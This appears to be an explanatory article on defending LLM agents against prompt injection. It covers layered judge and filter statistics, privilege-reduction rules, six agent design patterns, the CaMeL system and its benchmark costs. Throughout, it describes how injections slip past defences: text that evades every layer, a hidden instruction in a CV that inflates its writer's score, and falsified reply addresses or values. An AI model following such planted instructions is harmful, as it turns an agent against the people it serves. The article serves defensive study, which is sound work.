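*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often two safety checks missed the same action, using 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. A set of 174 fixed text rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. This may be because the rules search for patterns in the action's text and do not use a language model.

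A better score for one layer may not improve the whole defense. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer missed about 20% fewer of the harmful actions, but a stack of three judges plus the rules caught no more, because each action the new rules caught had already been caught by at least one judge.

Yang's test did not include an adaptive attacker, who could search for text that passes every layer at once. The rule layer alone missed 52.9% of actions in a collection outside the rules' usual subject, even though nobody was trying to evade it.

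False alarms also add up if the application blocks whatever either filter flags. Two independent filters, each with a 1% false-positive rate, together flag about 2% of harmless texts. In the application with a million prompts and 1,000 attacks, two such filters that each detect 90% of attacks would catch 990 attacks, compared with 900 for one filter, but would raise about 19,900 false alarms, compared with 9,990. Only about 5% of the flagged prompts would be attacks.

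### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Because a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, David C advises developers to rely more on safeguards outside the model. If the model controls a tool, they should assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to that tool. Ordinary code can limit what the tool does, and rewording an attack does not change how the code works.

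He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Once the company's assistant opens the supplier's email, it could still send the company a message, as the supplier could, but it could not open private files. An instruction to forward a private file would then fail even if every filter missed it.

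The restriction also interferes with legitimate work. The employee wants the assistant to check the invoice against internal payment rules, which the supplier is not allowed to see. The developer would have to move that check to a separate step, which might receive only the invoice number and amount.

Fixed rules on actions can protect the steps that need more access. A program could block any reply to an address not in the company's supplier records, or any payment above a set limit. It can apply these rules without determining whether an email is an attack.

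When a rule cannot determine whether an action is safe, the application can ask a person to approve it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Even an attentive person may not understand a technical command or notice data concealed in an ordinary-looking message. Reviewing an email is fairly easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant.

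Logging can reveal the attempts that lead up to the first successful attack, but it does not prevent that attack. David C suggests recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to build agents that follow this principle to some degree.

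| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
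| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Falsify the text or values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and uses other models to read outside text | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its final answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

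The patterns make an agent less flexible. An action selector is easy to secure, but its developer has to foresee every useful action. Committing to a plan barely restricts an email assistant, because its choice of steps rarely needs to depend on what a stranger has written. It is more restrictive in tasks where one result determines the next step.

Isolation does not fully protect the recruiting application. If a separate model scores each CV, a hidden instruction in one CV cannot change another candidate's score or trigger an email. It can still raise the score of the candidate who wrote it, which was the purpose of the attack.

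### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns. Its name stands for Capabilities for Machine Learning, and it builds on the same security tradition as Hardy's capabilities. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. For the supplier's invoice, they would work as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the employee's request but not the email. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python to find the invoice, extract its details, check them and send a reply.
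2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs details from the email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. It stores the results as variables, and the privileged model never sees their contents.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy written in code checks these tags and allows or denies the call.

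An instruction in the email to forward a private file may fool the quarantined model, but it cannot add a step to the program. The attacker might instead supply a false reply address for a step that already exists. CaMeL needs the tags so that a policy can block private information from being sent to an address that came from the email. The program could still use a false invoice amount if the policies allow it.

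CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so it may reject the last step after the earlier ones have taken time and money. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore add a check of the whole program before it runs. Their version can also enforce requirements that span several steps, such as closing every incident ticket that the agent opens.

### What the protection costs

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL and several other defences on 15 open models, 13 of them small. In four of the defences, the agent's own model writes the plan or policy that the software then enforces. In the fifth, their own CapLite, the model proposes a plan before it reads any outside text, and fixed code allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other target.

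| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.9% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 3.1% | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 1.5% | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped all but 20 of 13,935 attacks, but agents using it completed fewer than half as many tasks as undefended ones and used more than three times as many tokens. Much of the drop in completed tasks came from models failing to write a working program, which happened in 68% of one model's runs. With Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, mistakes in a model's plan or policy could also let attacks through. CapLite's result of zero successful attacks follows largely from its design and excludes attacks that only change the agent's final answer, which CapLite does not try to prevent.

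*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Protecting each agent separately with CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded because text that one agent treated as untrusted could reach the next as an instruction from its user. An extended version of CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text separate from user instructions when agents communicate, reduced the rate to 0.0%. The protection made agents less useful, but this loss tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task.

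The results also depend on the policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on, but its usefulness collapsed. With them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified check on shell commands that used CaMeL's main principle but not its full system, and found that it did not measurably reduce attacks. The paper limits that conclusion to its own adaptation.

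*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares CaMeL directly with filters. On newly generated attacks, 17.5% succeeded with no defence, 7.5% with a DeBERTa classifier and 2.5% with CaMeL. The agent completed 40% of tasks with the classifier and 27.5% with CaMeL. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections, 7.5% of attacks also succeeded, but the agent completed 90% of tasks. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of about 40 cases, so the gap between CaMeL and the filters may be only two attacks.

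### The case for keeping filters

Restrictions on actions do little about a jailbreak, where the harm is in the answer. They also leave an attacker some influence over summaries, extracted values and the text of messages. A filter may catch some of these attacks, and its flags can alert an operator to someone who is still testing attacks. It also makes attacks take more work. For example, testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's newer classifier system and found only one serious vulnerability.

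OpenAI still expects to need this kind of defence. Fortune (2025) reports that in December 2025 the company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". According to The Decoder, OpenAI considers firm guarantees "challenging" but expects to reduce the risk through a cycle of detecting attacks and responding quickly. It also advises users to give agents specific instructions instead of asking them to read an inbox and do whatever the emails require. Ma and colleagues' results support this advice, since attacks succeeded much more often when the user had let the text the agent read determine what it should do.

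Filters may have to look for different evidence as attacks change. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. An attack written as a plausible business request may contain none of the explicit override wording that Prompt Guard 2 looks for.

Anthropic's newer models also resist injection better than their predecessors. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, although a true success rate of 2% could produce that result. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A company whose agent reads thousands of strangers' messages still has to plan for the attacks that get through. David C tells buyers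 to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk.
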